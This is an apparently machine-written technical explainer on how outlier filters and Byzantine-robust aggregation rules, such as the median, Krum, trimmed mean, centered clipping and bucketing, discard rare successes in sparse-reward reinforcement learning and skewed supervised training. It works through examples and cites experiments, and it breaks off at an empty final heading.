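# Outlier filters and rare successes in sparse-reward reinforcement learning

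## How a policy learns from rewards, and why outliers are filtered

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a rule scores the result with a number, and the training procedure changes the program to make actions that scored well more likely. On a hard task, nearly every attempt scores zero, and the rare attempt that scores more looks statistically like a bad data point. Many training systems try to get rid of bad data points with outlier filters, which are rules that remove, shrink or cap a contribution because it lies far from the rest.

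Suppose that 64 computers, each with a different owner, work on the same difficult mathematics problem. Each runs a copy of the same language model, writes one solution and sends the text to all the others. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) describe training arrangements of this kind in *Hail to the Thief*, where an automatic check gives a solution 1 if its format and final answer are right and 0 otherwise. In this example, one solution gets 1 and the other 63 get 0.

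The model on that machine may have solved the problem, in which case this is the only one of the 64 texts that shows how. Or it may be a false success, a rollout wrongly recorded as a success because the check made an error or the owner forged the solution. The people running the training have to decide in advance how to handle such a result, and a simple filter can judge it only by how much it differs from the other 63.

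### Rollouts, rewards and the policy gradient

The policy is the program being trained. It assigns a probability to every possible action in every situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A rollout, also called a trajectory or completion, is one complete attempt by the policy at a task. When the reward is binary, a rollout is a success if its reward is 1 and a failure if its reward is 0. The success rate p is the probability that a rollout from the current policy succeeds. A reward is sparse if it is given only for an outcome the policy rarely reaches, with nothing for partial progress.

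The policy's probabilities depend on its parameters θ, often billions of numbers. The policy gradient is the direction of change in θ that raises expected reward. Computing it exactly would take a sum over every possible rollout, so training procedures estimate it from a sample. The classic estimator is REINFORCE. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives its update in a general form, which for a single reward R at the end of the rollout comes down to

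θ ← θ + α (R − b) Σₜ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ)

Here πθ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy takes action aₜ in situation sₜ, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction in parameter space that makes this action more likely. The step size is α, and b is the baseline, a reference reward. The difference R − b is the advantage. The update makes all the actions of the rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In practice, the procedure averages the update over a batch of rollouts before applying it.

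The baseline is meant to reduce noise. Plain REINFORCE is right on average, but its estimates vary so much from batch to batch that learning can be slow (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025). Subtracting b leaves the average estimate unchanged as long as b does not depend on the action. The probabilities of all actions sum to one, so an equal push on every action cancels out.

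Sparse rewards make the gradient estimate noisier. Suppose a rollout succeeds with probability p = 0.001, and the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Without a baseline, only successes contribute to the estimate, and about 94% of 64-rollout batches contain none. With the average reward as the baseline, a success has an advantage of 0.999 and a failure has an advantage of −0.001.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training language models on mathematics, gets its baseline from the rollouts themselves. Earlier methods trained a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. GRPO instead samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and scores each against the others:

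Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Every token in rollout i receives the same advantage Aᵢ. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 rollouts, which matches the number of machines in the opening example. If one rollout in such a group succeeds, the mean reward is 1/64 and the standard deviation is about 0.124, so the success has an advantage of √63, or about 7.94, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.126. If all 64 fail, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the group.

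Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes much more weight. In a group with 32 successes, each success has an advantage of 1, while a lone success would have an advantage of about 8. The variant Dr. GRPO omits the division, which reduces this ratio to about two. That removes a bias towards prompts on which nearly all answers agree, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it also gives less weight to questions the model almost always fails, where a few correct answers may be the most useful signal available. GRPO also limits how far one batch can shift the probability of a token, as the older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) does.

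### Heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if it produces extreme values far more often than a normal distribution would. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, use the example of the density 3x⁻⁴ for x ≥ 1, which has mean 1.5 and variance 0.75. The chance of a draw more than five standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 200, compared with about 1 in 3.5 million for a normal distribution. Someone who expects normal data would reasonably suspect a fault on seeing such a draw, even though it is a valid sample from this distribution.

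An outlier filter measures how far a value lies from the mean relative to the spread of the data, so a success can be an outlier even though a binary reward never exceeds 1. If p is the probability of success, a success lies √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the mean reward, or 31.6 at p = 0.001.

### Why anyone filters

In large training runs, many workers each compute an update from their own data or rollouts, and a server combines the updates with an aggregation rule, by default the mean. Some workers will be faulty, and others may be hostile. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, mention corrupted data and malfunctions in the cheap hardware of mobile phones. The literature covers all these cases with the pessimistic assumption of a Byzantine worker, which may send anything, through fault or malice, and may know what everyone else is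 sending. A malicious worker is more plainly called an attacker. The attacker share δ is the fraction of workers or submissions that a method assumes may be corrupt.

The mean offers no protection against even one Byzantine worker. If four honest workers send 2, 3, 4 and 7, their mean is 4, but a fifth worker can make the overall mean 20 by sending 5 × 20 − 16 = 84. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that the same is true for vectors of any dimension and for any weighted sum in which every worker has a fixed nonzero weight. A single Byzantine worker can make the result equal any vector.

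Outliers are also filtered because noise alone can produce harmful ones. One very large gradient can move the parameters far from where they were. In reinforcement learning the damage can then compound, because the damaged policy generates the next rollouts, whereas a supervised learner would still have its old data set. Even without such a jump, the mean is a poor estimator under heavy tails. If we know only that the variance σ² is finite, the best general guarantee is that the error of the mean of n samples exceeds about 1,000 σ/√n at most one time in a million. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, show that a better estimator, the median of means, reduces the multiplier to about 21.

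A filter can act at different points in this process. A reward filter changes or caps the score but keeps the attempt. A rollout filter discards whole attempts, as when the machines in the opening example reject a solution that another machine has shared. An update filter runs on the server, after each worker has averaged the gradients of many rollouts into one vector. *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) filters at this stage. The average has already combined any success with the failures around it, so the server cannot tell them apart.

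### The standard filters on five numbers

The examples below apply each rule to the same five values, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 84. The mean of all five is 20, but the mean without the outlier, 84, is 4.

Most people would first think of a cut-off by standard deviations. This rule computes the mean μ and the standard deviation s, drops every x with |x − μ| > k·s, and averages what remains, with k usually 2 or 3. Here the outlier inflates s to about 32.0. As a result, 84 lies only 1.997 standard deviations above the mean, and a cut-off at k = 2 drops nothing and returns 20. None of n values can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from their mean, and for five values that limit is exactly 2. (A lone success in a GRPO group lies exactly at this limit, which is where the √63 comes from.) With k = 1.5 the rule drops 84 and returns 4.

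The median avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on how far away the extremes are. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines the coordinate-wise median as the vector whose j-th entry is median(x₁ⱼ, …, xₙⱼ), the ordinary median of the j-th coordinates. The median of the five numbers is 4, and it would still be 4 if the last worker had sent 84 million.

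The geometric median treats each vector as a whole. It is the point z that minimises Σᵢ ‖z − xᵢ‖, the total distance to all the inputs. Chen, Su and Xu (2017) note in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* that squaring the distances in this formula gives the mean, so the robustness comes entirely from leaving them unsquared. On a line the geometric median is the ordinary median, so the answer is again 4. Its total distance to the inputs is 86, compared with 128 for the mean of 20. In two dimensions the geometric median can differ from the coordinate-wise median. For the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0) and the geometric median is roughly (0.21, 0.21). The geometric median can withstand arbitrary corruption as long as the corrupt inputs hold less than half of the total weight.

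The trimmed mean removes the largest fraction β and the smallest fraction β of the values in each coordinate, then averages the remaining (1 − 2β)n. With β = 0.2, it removes the honest 2 along with the 84, and the average is (3 + 4 + 7)/3, or about 4.67. Trimming always removes values from both ends, whether or not anything is wrong with them.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, returns one of the inputs unchanged. With n workers of whom up to f may be Byzantine, each input gets the score

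s(i) = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 inputs nearest to xᵢ

and the lowest score wins. The rule needs n > 2f + 2, so five workers can afford f = 1, and each input is then compared with its two nearest neighbours. The value 3 scores 1 + 1 = 2, the values 2 and 4 score 5 each, 7 scores 25 and 84 scores 12,329. Krum returns 3. The restriction to near neighbours is essential. If the sum ran over all inputs, several attackers could send remote vectors that drag the overall centre away, while a last one sends that displaced centre and wins.

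Practitioners tend to prefer MultiKrum, which averages the m inputs with the lowest scores. With m = 4, it drops 84 and returns 4. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. They count one more neighbour than the original definition does, which changes plain Krum's output on these five numbers from 3 to 4.

The median of means splits the data into k blocks of roughly equal size, computes the mean Zⱼ of each block, and returns median(Z₁, …, Z_k). If the numbers arrive as 3, 7, 2, 84, 4, the blocks (3, 7), (2, 84) and (4) have means 5, 43 and 4, so the result is 5. The formal definition requires at least two values per block, so five numbers are too few for three blocks. Each block mean has a good chance of being close to the true mean, and the median is far off only if at least half the block means are. Chen and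 colleagues use the same construction for gradients, with the geometric median in place of the ordinary one.

Norm clipping keeps every vector but multiplies each by min(1, C/‖xᵢ‖), so any vector longer than a chosen length C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction. With C = 10, the 84 becomes 10 and the mean becomes 5.2. Many training programs clip only once, after averaging, which is weaker. Here it would reduce the plain mean of 20 to 10, and the attacker would still be responsible for most of it.

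### What any robust rule gives up

Yin and colleagues remark that a server that always outputs zero is perfectly safe from Byzantine workers but useless. For m machines with N data points each, they show that on well-behaved (strongly convex) problems no method can bring the error below the order of δ/√N + 1/√(Nm), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Adding machines shrinks only the second term.

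Bareilles and colleagues measure the loss for a single round of aggregation with a robustness coefficient, which is the squared distance between a rule's output and the honest mean, divided by the variance of the honest inputs, in the worst case. For every rule it is at least f/(n − 2f), which is 1/3 for five workers and one possible attacker. In one case that reaches this bound, four workers send 0 and one sends 1. Any robust rule has to return 0, because the 1 may come from an attacker. But the attacker may equally be one of the four, in which case the honest mean is 1/4 and the rule has discarded the only honest value that, like a rare success, differed from the rest.

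## What common filters do to one success among many failures

When rewards are binary, the success rate p and the REINFORCE update are enough to calculate exactly how much learning signal an outlier filter removes.

### Where the learning signal is

For a rollout τ, the score vector ∇log π(τ) is the sum of the token gradients in the REINFORCE update, and it points in the direction that makes the whole rollout more likely. Goel and Li (2026), in *Speeding up RL with high-leverage samples*, a post from the company Applied Compute, derive its average separately for successes and failures. The derivation uses the identity π(τ)∇log π(τ) = ∇π(τ). The probabilities of all successful rollouts add up to p, so their gradients add up to ∇p, and

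E[∇log π(τ) | success] = ∇p / p

The probabilities of the failures add up to 1 − p, which has gradient −∇p, so

E[∇log π(τ) | failure] = −∇p / (1 − p)

With binary rewards, the expected reward is the success probability p, so the policy gradient is ∇p. At p = 0.01, the score vector averages 100∇p over successes and about −1.01∇p over failures.

The contribution of successes or failures to the expected update is their frequency times their advantage times their average score vector. With the success probability p as the baseline, successes contribute p × (1 − p) × ∇p/p = (1 − p)∇p, and failures contribute (1 − p) × (−p) × (−∇p/(1 − p)) = p∇p. The total is ∇p, and successes supply a fraction 1 − p of it. At p = 0.01, the 1% of rollouts that succeed supply 99% of the expected gradient.

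If every success gets advantage A₁ and every failure gets A₀, the same multiplication gives an expected gradient of (A₁ − A₀)∇p. A filter on rewards just changes A₁ or A₀, so we can easily see its effect from this formula.

Goel and Li also compare the value of a single success with that of a single failure. They assume that the score vectors of both are equally noisy, because only a few tokens in a rollout affect the reward while all of them add noise. A success then has a signal-to-noise ratio (1 − p)/p times that of a failure. Averaging m rollouts improves the ratio by √m, so one success matches the average of ((1 − p)/p)² failures, which is 81 failures at p = 0.1 and 9,801 at p = 0.01. They define the leverage of a rollout as (1 − p)/p for a success and p/(1 − p) for a failure. Leverage averages 1 per rollout, and its sum over a batch is the effective number of rollouts in the batch.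 At p = 0.01, discarding every failure would remove 1% of this total, and discarding every success would remove 99%. Goel and Li use leverage to choose which rollouts to train on.

The assumption of equal noise may be wrong. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems and found that its internal states were far more alike across successes than across failures. Successes would then probably be less noisy than failures, and so worth even more than the formula gives.

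Decugis and colleagues describe GRPO as "sign-balanced", and in a group with success rate p, the advantages of the successes do add up to the same size as those of the failures. This is consistent with the 99% figure because the advantages are only the coefficients of the score vectors. The average score vector is (1 − p)/p times longer for successes than for failures, because the score vectors of the many failures mostly cancel one another.

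### The filters applied to one group

In a group of G rollouts with k successes, a success is √((G − k)/k) standard deviations above the mean. With only one success, this is √(G − 1), which exceeds 3 when G is greater than 10.

A cut-off at three standard deviations (the three-sigma rule) drops the successes when (G − k)/k is greater than 9, which happens when they make up less than 10% of the group. All successes have the same reward, so the rule drops either all of them or none. In a group of 64, it drops up to six successes but keeps all of them if there are seven. A stricter cut-off at two standard deviations drops successes when they make up less than 20% of the group. On easy prompts, the three-sigma rule drops the failures when they make up less than 10%.

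The median of the raw rewards is 0 whenever fewer than half of the rollouts succeed. Krum also returns 0 when there is one success among 64 rollouts, because each failure has dozens of neighbours at distance zero. A trimmed mean discards every success if their share is no larger than the share it trims from the top. With β = 0.1 and 64 rewards, it drops the six highest and the six lowest. If ten rollouts succeeded, four successes would remain among 52 rewards, and the estimated success rate would be 0.077 instead of the observed 0.156.

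Filters on gradients have a similar problem. A rollout's contribution to the gradient is its advantage times its score vector, and at p = 0.01 the advantage of a success is 99 times as large in magnitude as that of a failure. Unless the success's score vector is shorter by a similar factor, its contribution to the gradient stands out by length alone.

After the filter removes the successes, the policy's update depends on the baseline. If the procedure computed the baseline before filtering, the failures keep their advantage of −p, and the expected gradient is p∇p. The direction is still right, but at p = 0.01 the step is a hundredth of its proper length. If the procedure recomputes the baseline on the remaining rollouts, the policy learns nothing, as in a group where every rollout fails. The policy also learns nothing if a filter keeps the successful rollout but resets its reward to 0, because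 successes and failures then have the same advantage, so A₁ − A₀ is zero for any baseline.

Decugis and colleagues include a milder filter in their comparison of advantage formulas, a cap that limits each advantage to the range from −c to c. With c = 0.2 and p = 0.01, the cap cuts the advantage of a success from 0.99 to 0.2 and does not change the advantage of a failure, so the expected gradient is 0.21∇p. A cap at 0.01, the size of a failure's advantage, would leave 0.02∇p.

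For a single prompt, none of these filters turns the expected gradient in a wrong direction. But in a batch of many prompts, a three-sigma rule shrinks or deletes the gradient from a prompt with a 1% success rate and leaves the gradient from a prompt with a 50% success rate unchanged, so training mostly reinforces what the policy can already do.

### The cost in learning time

The smallest example with a learning curve is a policy with two actions, one right and one wrong, and a single parameter θ. It picks the right action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the sigmoid of θ. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) used policies of this form to derive exact learning dynamics, assuming very small steps and infinitely large batches. It studied two tasks with a shared parameter, but one task is enough here.

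For the sigmoid, ∇p is p(1 − p). Unfiltered training therefore moves θ at the rate p(1 − p), and p itself grows at the rate

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

where t is the number of steps times the step size. Integrating 1/(p²(1 − p)²) from p = 0.01 to p = 0.1 gives a learning time of about 95 units. If only the failures remain and the baseline stays at p, the gradient shrinks by another factor of p. The growth rate becomes p³(1 − p)², and the same improvement takes about 5,140 units, or 54 times as long. This is exactly the range in which a three-sigma rule removes every success.

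| What the learner uses | Rate of change of θ | Time from p = 0.01 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A teacher who always shows the right action | 1 − p | 2.5 |
| All rollouts | p(1 − p) | 95 |
| All rollouts, advantages capped at 0.2 | (0.2 + p) p(1 − p) | 422 |
| Failures only, baseline still p | p²(1 − p) | 5,140 |
| Failures only, baseline recomputed | 0 | never |

The first row is the supervised case, which Schaul and colleagues use as a contrast. A supervised learner sees the right action every time, but a reinforcement learner sees it only when its own policy produces it, which adds the first extra factor of p. Removing the successes adds a second. The penalty grows as success gets rarer. Going from p = 0.001 to 0.1 takes about 1,000 units unfiltered and about 502,000 from failures alone.

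These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts for a language model. A language model shares its parameters across prompts, so progress on easier problems can raise or lower p on a hard one. Schaul and colleagues found that when tasks compete for a shared parameter, learning one can stall the other for a long time. The example also assumes infinitely large batches, which remove all noise. By the leverage calculation, failures at p = 0.01 hold only 1% of the information in a batch, so estimating the direction equally well without the successes would take about 100 times as many rollouts. Finally, the example has only one wrong action, so making it less likely has to make the right one more likely. When a problem has thousands of wrong answers, making the few sampled ones less likely mostly raises the probability of other wrong answers.

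### Averaging before filtering

A filter does much less damage when it compares each worker's average over its own rollouts, provided that average usually includes a success. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance of at least one success in m rollouts as 1 − (1 − p)^m, where p is the chance that a single rollout succeeds. This is about mp when mp is small. At p = 0.01, a worker needs 69 rollouts for an even chance of at least one success and 299 for a 95% chance.

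Suppose that many honest workers each average the rewards from 69 rollouts, with a success rate of 0.01. The number of successes per worker has a mean of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.83, so a three-sigma rule removes only the workers with four or more successes. Those workers produced about 3% of all successes, whereas the same rule applied to single rollouts would remove every success. The median of the workers' averages is 1/69, or about 0.0145, while the median of single rollouts is zero. It still differs from the true mean of 0.01, as the median of skewed data generally does. With 68 rollouts per worker, the median of the averages would be zero.

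Averaging each worker's rollouts before filtering suits the problem of corrupt workers, because a corrupt worker's bad rollouts all go into its own average. It does little against false successes that occur across all workers. If one rollout in a hundred is a false success, about half of all averages of 69 rollouts will contain at least one, and those averages will look the same as ones that contain real successes.

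### The median as a baseline

The median can also be subtracted from every rollout's reward before averaging as usual, which has almost the opposite effect. If one rollout in a group succeeds, the median is 0, so the success keeps its full advantage of 1 and the failures get 0. The expected gradient is (1 − 0)∇p = ∇p, the same as without any filter, and in large batches the two-action policy would again need about 95 units of time.

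*MC-GRPO* (Kim, January 2026) proposes a median baseline for training with very few rollouts per prompt. It addresses what Kim calls advantage sign flips. In a small group, one high reward can raise the mean above the reward of a rollout that is better than the policy's average. That rollout then gets a negative advantage, and the update makes it less likely.

To measure how often small samples give an advantage the wrong sign, Kim sampled 128 rollouts for each of 250 prompts and treated the signs computed from the full set as correct. Kim then counted how often the sign changed in subsets of two, four or eight rollouts. Flips were most common with two or four rollouts, and a median baseline produced fewer flips than a mean baseline in all three model and data combinations. In a separate experiment, Kim reversed a fraction of the advantages during training. Accuracy fell steadily as the fraction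 grew, and reversing 5% of the advantages lowered it by about four percentage points.

MC-GRPO samples G + 1 rollouts, one more than it needs, so that the group size is odd and one rollout is the median, with an advantage of zero. It drops this rollout and trains on the other G. To compute advantages, it also divides by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the rewards from their median, instead of the standard deviation.

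Kim tested five combinations of model and data set, using grade-school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (Math-500). Accuracy was higher than with GRPO by 1.4 to 4.6 percentage points with G = 2, 2.2 to 2.7 points with G = 4, and almost zero to 2.6 points with G = 8. The largest gain, from 78.92% to 83.54%, was on GSM8K with the model Qwen3-1.7B. As a control, Kim gave GRPO the extra rollout, kept the mean baseline and dropped the rollout with the smallest advantage. That reached only 79.68%, so extra sampling doesn't seem to explain the gain. The comparison isn't quite clean, because Kim's main results list the 83.54% run with 3 + 1 rollouts per prompt, while the control experiment lists it with 2 + 1.

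The sign-flip argument applies only to rewards with at least three levels. With rewards of 0 and 1, the mean of a group containing both lies strictly between them, so every success gets a positive advantage and every failure a negative one. Kim's GSM8K reward has three levels: 2 for an exact match, 1.5 for a numerically equal answer in a different form, and 0 otherwise. If a policy usually scores 0 but a group of two scores 1.5 and 2, the mean is 1.75 and training discourages the correct answer that scored 1.5. On Math-500 the accuracy reward is either 2 or 0, and only adding a separate point for the answer's format produces intermediate totals. Without that point, sign flips can't explain the gains there.

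Decugis and colleagues show that, with strictly binary rewards, a model trained with a median baseline learns only from successes when its success rate is below one half and only from failures when it is above. Most of Kim's models already solved well over half of their problems, so in a typical group the median would have been the reward for a correct answer, and the failures would have driven the update. Kim's results therefore provide little evidence about lone successes. Binary rewards also cause a problem when Kim divides by the median absolute deviation. In an odd-sized group, more than half of the rewards equal the median, so this deviation is zero, and the size of the advantage depends on the small constant that Kim adds to avoid dividing by zero.

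*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by keeping the standard deviation as the divisor. Its baseline is an adjustable quantile of the group's rewards. At the 0.4 quantile, for example, the model trains only on successes for prompts with a success rate of up to 60%, and only on failures for easier prompts. A lone success among 64 rollouts would get an advantage of 8.06, slightly more than the 7.94 that GRPO gives it. With a tuned quantile, about 80% of the rollouts had no effect on the update, yet single-attempt accuracy on competition mathematics improved.

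They were concerned about the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over different outputs. In their runs, rollouts with negative advantages increased entropy early in training, and accuracy later stopped improving. Learning only from successes on hard prompts keeps entropy down. Decugis and colleagues warn that reinforcing successes too strongly can instead concentrate the policy on a few similar solutions. They recommend favouring successes only while success rates are low.

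### How noisy a single success is

None of this makes a lone success a reliable guide. It may contain the right answer along with a hundred irrelevant choices of wording, and the update makes all of them more likely. Li and colleagues give the squared signal-to-noise ratio of a GRPO update from a group with k successes as

‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / (V₁/k + V₀/(G − k))

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average score vectors of successes and failures, and V₁ and V₀ are their variances. If the variances are equal and G = 64, a group with 32 successes has a squared ratio about 16 times that of a group with one, for the same μ₁ − μ₀. Li and colleagues conclude that the ratio rises with the number of successes. With equal variances that is true only up to half the group, after which the failures become the scarce side.

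The longer average score vector of rare successes may not make up for this. From the two averages above, μ₁ − μ₀ = ∇p/(p(1 − p)). This difference would grow quickly as p fell if ∇p stayed the same size, but ∇p usually shrinks too. For the sigmoid policy, ∇p = p(1 − p), so the difference is always 1 and a rare success gets no compensation.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare successes, and it amplifies this noise along with them. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) leaves the division out for this reason. The division would scale up a group with one success, relative to a balanced group, by about 1.5 times in groups of eight and about four times in groups of 64. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) also describes the signal as weakest relative to noise when the success rate is near zero, because the gradient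 then depends on one or two rollouts.

The mean baseline itself slightly reduces the advantage of rare successes. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that on hard prompts the group mean is too high on average once we exclude groups whose rollouts all had the same outcome, which provide no learning signal. At p = 0.01 and G = 8, the mean in the remaining groups averages about 0.13, so before any division by the standard deviation, a success has an average advantage of 0.87 when the true value is 0.99. With 64 rollouts per group, the average advantage is 0.98.

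This noise averages out over many groups, so it is a reason to collect more data. Under the same assumptions, about 16 groups with one success each are together as precise as one balanced group. But if a filter removes the successes, more groups add only the weak signal from failures, or nothing if the procedure recomputes the baseline.

Decugis and colleagues found that giving moderately more weight to hard prompts helped a smaller model but made little difference to a larger one. Their rule gives the most weight to prompts with a success rate of about one third, while their GRPO baseline gives the most to those with a rate of one half. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the rule raised the share of programming problems solved at the first attempt from 37.4% to 40.3%. A 32-billion-parameter model solved 61.2%, compared with 62.0% for GRPO. They also tested a rule that trains on a rollout only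 if it is the sole success among eight. With the smaller model, this rule reached 33.8%, which is below GRPO, though the margins of error overlap. This may be partly because the rule excludes every group with two or more successes, and those groups become more common as the model improves.

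## Median-based aggregation on skewed data with no attackers

Filters can remove rare but valid data in supervised learning too. Karimireddy and colleagues studied workers that compute gradients from labelled examples, none of them faulty or hostile. They call the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum "middle-seekers" because each returns a value near the middle of its inputs. Training needs the mean of the honest gradients, which can be far from the middle when the data is skewed.

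### The counterexamples

Suppose an odd number of workers each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median and Krum can only return one of the inputs, so they always output +1 or −1. With 101 workers, the plain average has a typical error of about 0.1, while the median has an error of exactly 1 however many workers there are.

The median's errors cancel out over many rounds if the coin is fair, but not if it is unfair. If +1 has probability 0.6, the true mean is 0.2, but the median of 101 workers is +1 in about 98% of rounds. A single worker's value is correct on average, so adding workers makes the median more biased.

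The same thing happens on smooth data with a single peak. For the heavy-tailed density 3x⁻⁴, which has mean 1.5, the chance of a draw above x is 1/x³, so the median is the cube root of 2, or about 1.26. The average of 13 workers has a standard error of 0.24, which equals the gap between the median and the mean. Adding workers brings the average closer to 1.5 but the median closer to 1.26. Other filters are also biased low once they remove anything. With many workers and an assumed attacker share of 20%, Krum tends towards 1.23, because the inputs it ignores lie in the right tail. A trimmed mean that drops 10% from each end tends towards 1.34.

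This can cause a training failure. If each worker draws a value ξ from this density and sends the gradient θ − ξ, the average loss is lowest at θ = 1.5. But a server that takes the median of the gradients stops updating θ when it reaches the median of the draws, about 1.26.

Theorem I of the 2021 paper generalises this. On some simple convex problems with bounded-variance gradients, ordinary distributed training converges to the optimum, but training with the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median or Krum almost surely does not. This holds for any number of workers, even if all are honest. Adding workers reduces only the random part of the error, not the distance between the middle of the gradients and their mean, which depends on the data.

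The theorem proves only that such problems exist. Karimireddy and colleagues think these rules may be good enough for standard image recognition with large batches, where the noise is nearly normal and the median is close to the mean. They advise caution with small batches, imbalanced data and language tasks.

### Digits with rare classes

Their experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They made each of the ten classes half as frequent as the one before, in both the training and test data, so the most common class was 512 times as frequent as the rarest. They shuffled the images and divided them among 16 nodes, each of which computed its gradient from one image per step. On average, a step therefore included eight images of the first class, four of the second, two of the third, one of the fourth, and one from the other six combined.

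With the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum, accuracy stopped rising at 75%, which is the share of the first two classes in the data. The network had learned to recognize those two classes but not the other eight. It would have scored about 20% on a test set with the same number of examples from each class.

Gradients from images of the same class are much closer to one another than to those of other classes, so the middle gradient nearly always comes from a common class. There is probably a second effect, because the gradients from a class's images shrink towards zero once the network recognises that class. After it has learned the first two classes, about three quarters of the gradients are close to zero, and so is their median. An image from a rare class is then much like one success among many failures.

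The trimmed mean and centered clipping, a rule the paper introduces, did not get stuck at 75%. The paper attributes this to both methods using gradients from the tail. But by default, its trimmed mean trims a share equal to the actual attacker share. With no attackers, it was just the ordinary mean, so its good result is not evidence about trimming.

The operator of a real system would not know that the attacker share is zero. In *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025), the share given to a robust rule is an estimate that must be at least as large as the true share. A cautious operator would therefore trim some values. With 16 nodes, dropping the highest and lowest values in each coordinate is enough to remove a lone image's gradient wherever it differs most from the rest.

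### Centered clipping

Centered clipping starts from a guess v₀, normally the previous round's result, and repeats the step

v_{l+1} = v_l + (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − v_l) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v_l‖)

Each step moves the estimate by the average of the inputs' differences from it, with each difference capped at τ in size. For the numbers 2, 3, 4, 7 and 84 again, with a starting estimate v₀ = 4 and τ = 10, the capped differences are −2, −1, 0, 3 and 10. Their average is 2, so the estimate moves to 6, compared with 20 for the plain mean. One step is usually enough in practice.

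Each input can move the estimate by at most τ/n in one step, but none loses its influence completely. With binary rewards, a starting estimate of 0 and τ = 0.2, the first step shrinks the signal from rare successes to 0.2p, whereas a median would give 0.

How much it shrinks depends on the clipping radius τ. In the convergence proof, τ is on the order of ρ/√δ, where δ is the attacker share and ρ² is the expected squared distance between two honest inputs. When δ = 0, the radius is infinite and the rule is the plain mean. For binary rewards, ρ² is 2p(1 − p), so for small p the radius is about √(2p/δ), ignoring constants. A success is at distance 1 from the failures, so it is left unclipped only if the attacker share is below roughly twice the success rate.

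The paper proves that, from a good enough starting point, the expected squared error is at most 4,000δρ² for attacker shares up to 10%. The constant is very loose and was not optimized. The digits experiment used a radius of 100, which may have been too large to clip much.

### Bucketing

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) studies workers that hold different kinds of data. Larger batches solve the problem when every worker draws from the same mix, but not when one worker has only examples of the digit seven, because its average gradient still reflects only sevens.

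Bucketing adds a step before any existing aggregation rule. The server shuffles the n inputs, splits them into buckets of s, averages each bucket and passes the averages to the rule. This reduces the expected squared distance between the rule's honest inputs by a factor of s. But one corrupt input corrupts the average of its whole bucket, so the corrupt share can grow by a factor of s.

The experiment used images of digits and 24 workers, none of them attackers, with each worker processing 32 images per step. In the harder setting, the most common digit was about 500 times as frequent as the rarest, and the data was sorted by digit before being divided among the workers. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

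| Rule | Mixed data | Sorted data | Sorted data, buckets of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.79 | 98.75 | 98.74 |
| Krum | 97.95 | 89.90 | 93.27 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72 | 80.36 | 95.59 |
| Geometric median | 98.62 | 82.60 | 97.34 |
| Centered clipping | 98.78 | 98.78 | 98.75 |

Using buckets of two recovered most of what the medians had lost, but all three rules that favor central values remained below the plain mean. Centered clipping with a radius of 10 matched the mean, which is better evidence for clipping than the earlier test.

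These rules can also do worse than the mean when there are attackers. In another test with sorted data, but with balanced classes, five of the 25 workers were attackers that copied one honest worker. Accuracy was 92.7% with the mean, 64.3% with the coordinate-wise median and 37.3% with Krum.

Buckets of two are far too small for rare successes. The median of the buckets is above zero only if more than half of them contain a success, which takes 69 rollouts per bucket at a success rate of p = 0.01. With buckets that large, corrupt submissions could spoil half of the buckets if they make up more than about 0.7% of all submissions. In general, a median over buckets can keep rare successes and resist attackers only if the attacker share is below about 0.7p. This limit does not apply when each worker averages its own rollouts.

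*ByzFL* (2025), a software library for testing robust rules, also warns that these rules can discard honest updates as outliers. As a remedy it offers mixing steps, including nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each input with the average of the inputs closest to it. This would not preserve a lone success among 64 rewards. With a tolerance of six attackers, each input becomes the average of its 58 nearest inputs, including itself, so the 63 zeros stay at zero and the success shrinks from 1 to 1/58.

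### Rare classes in recent experiments

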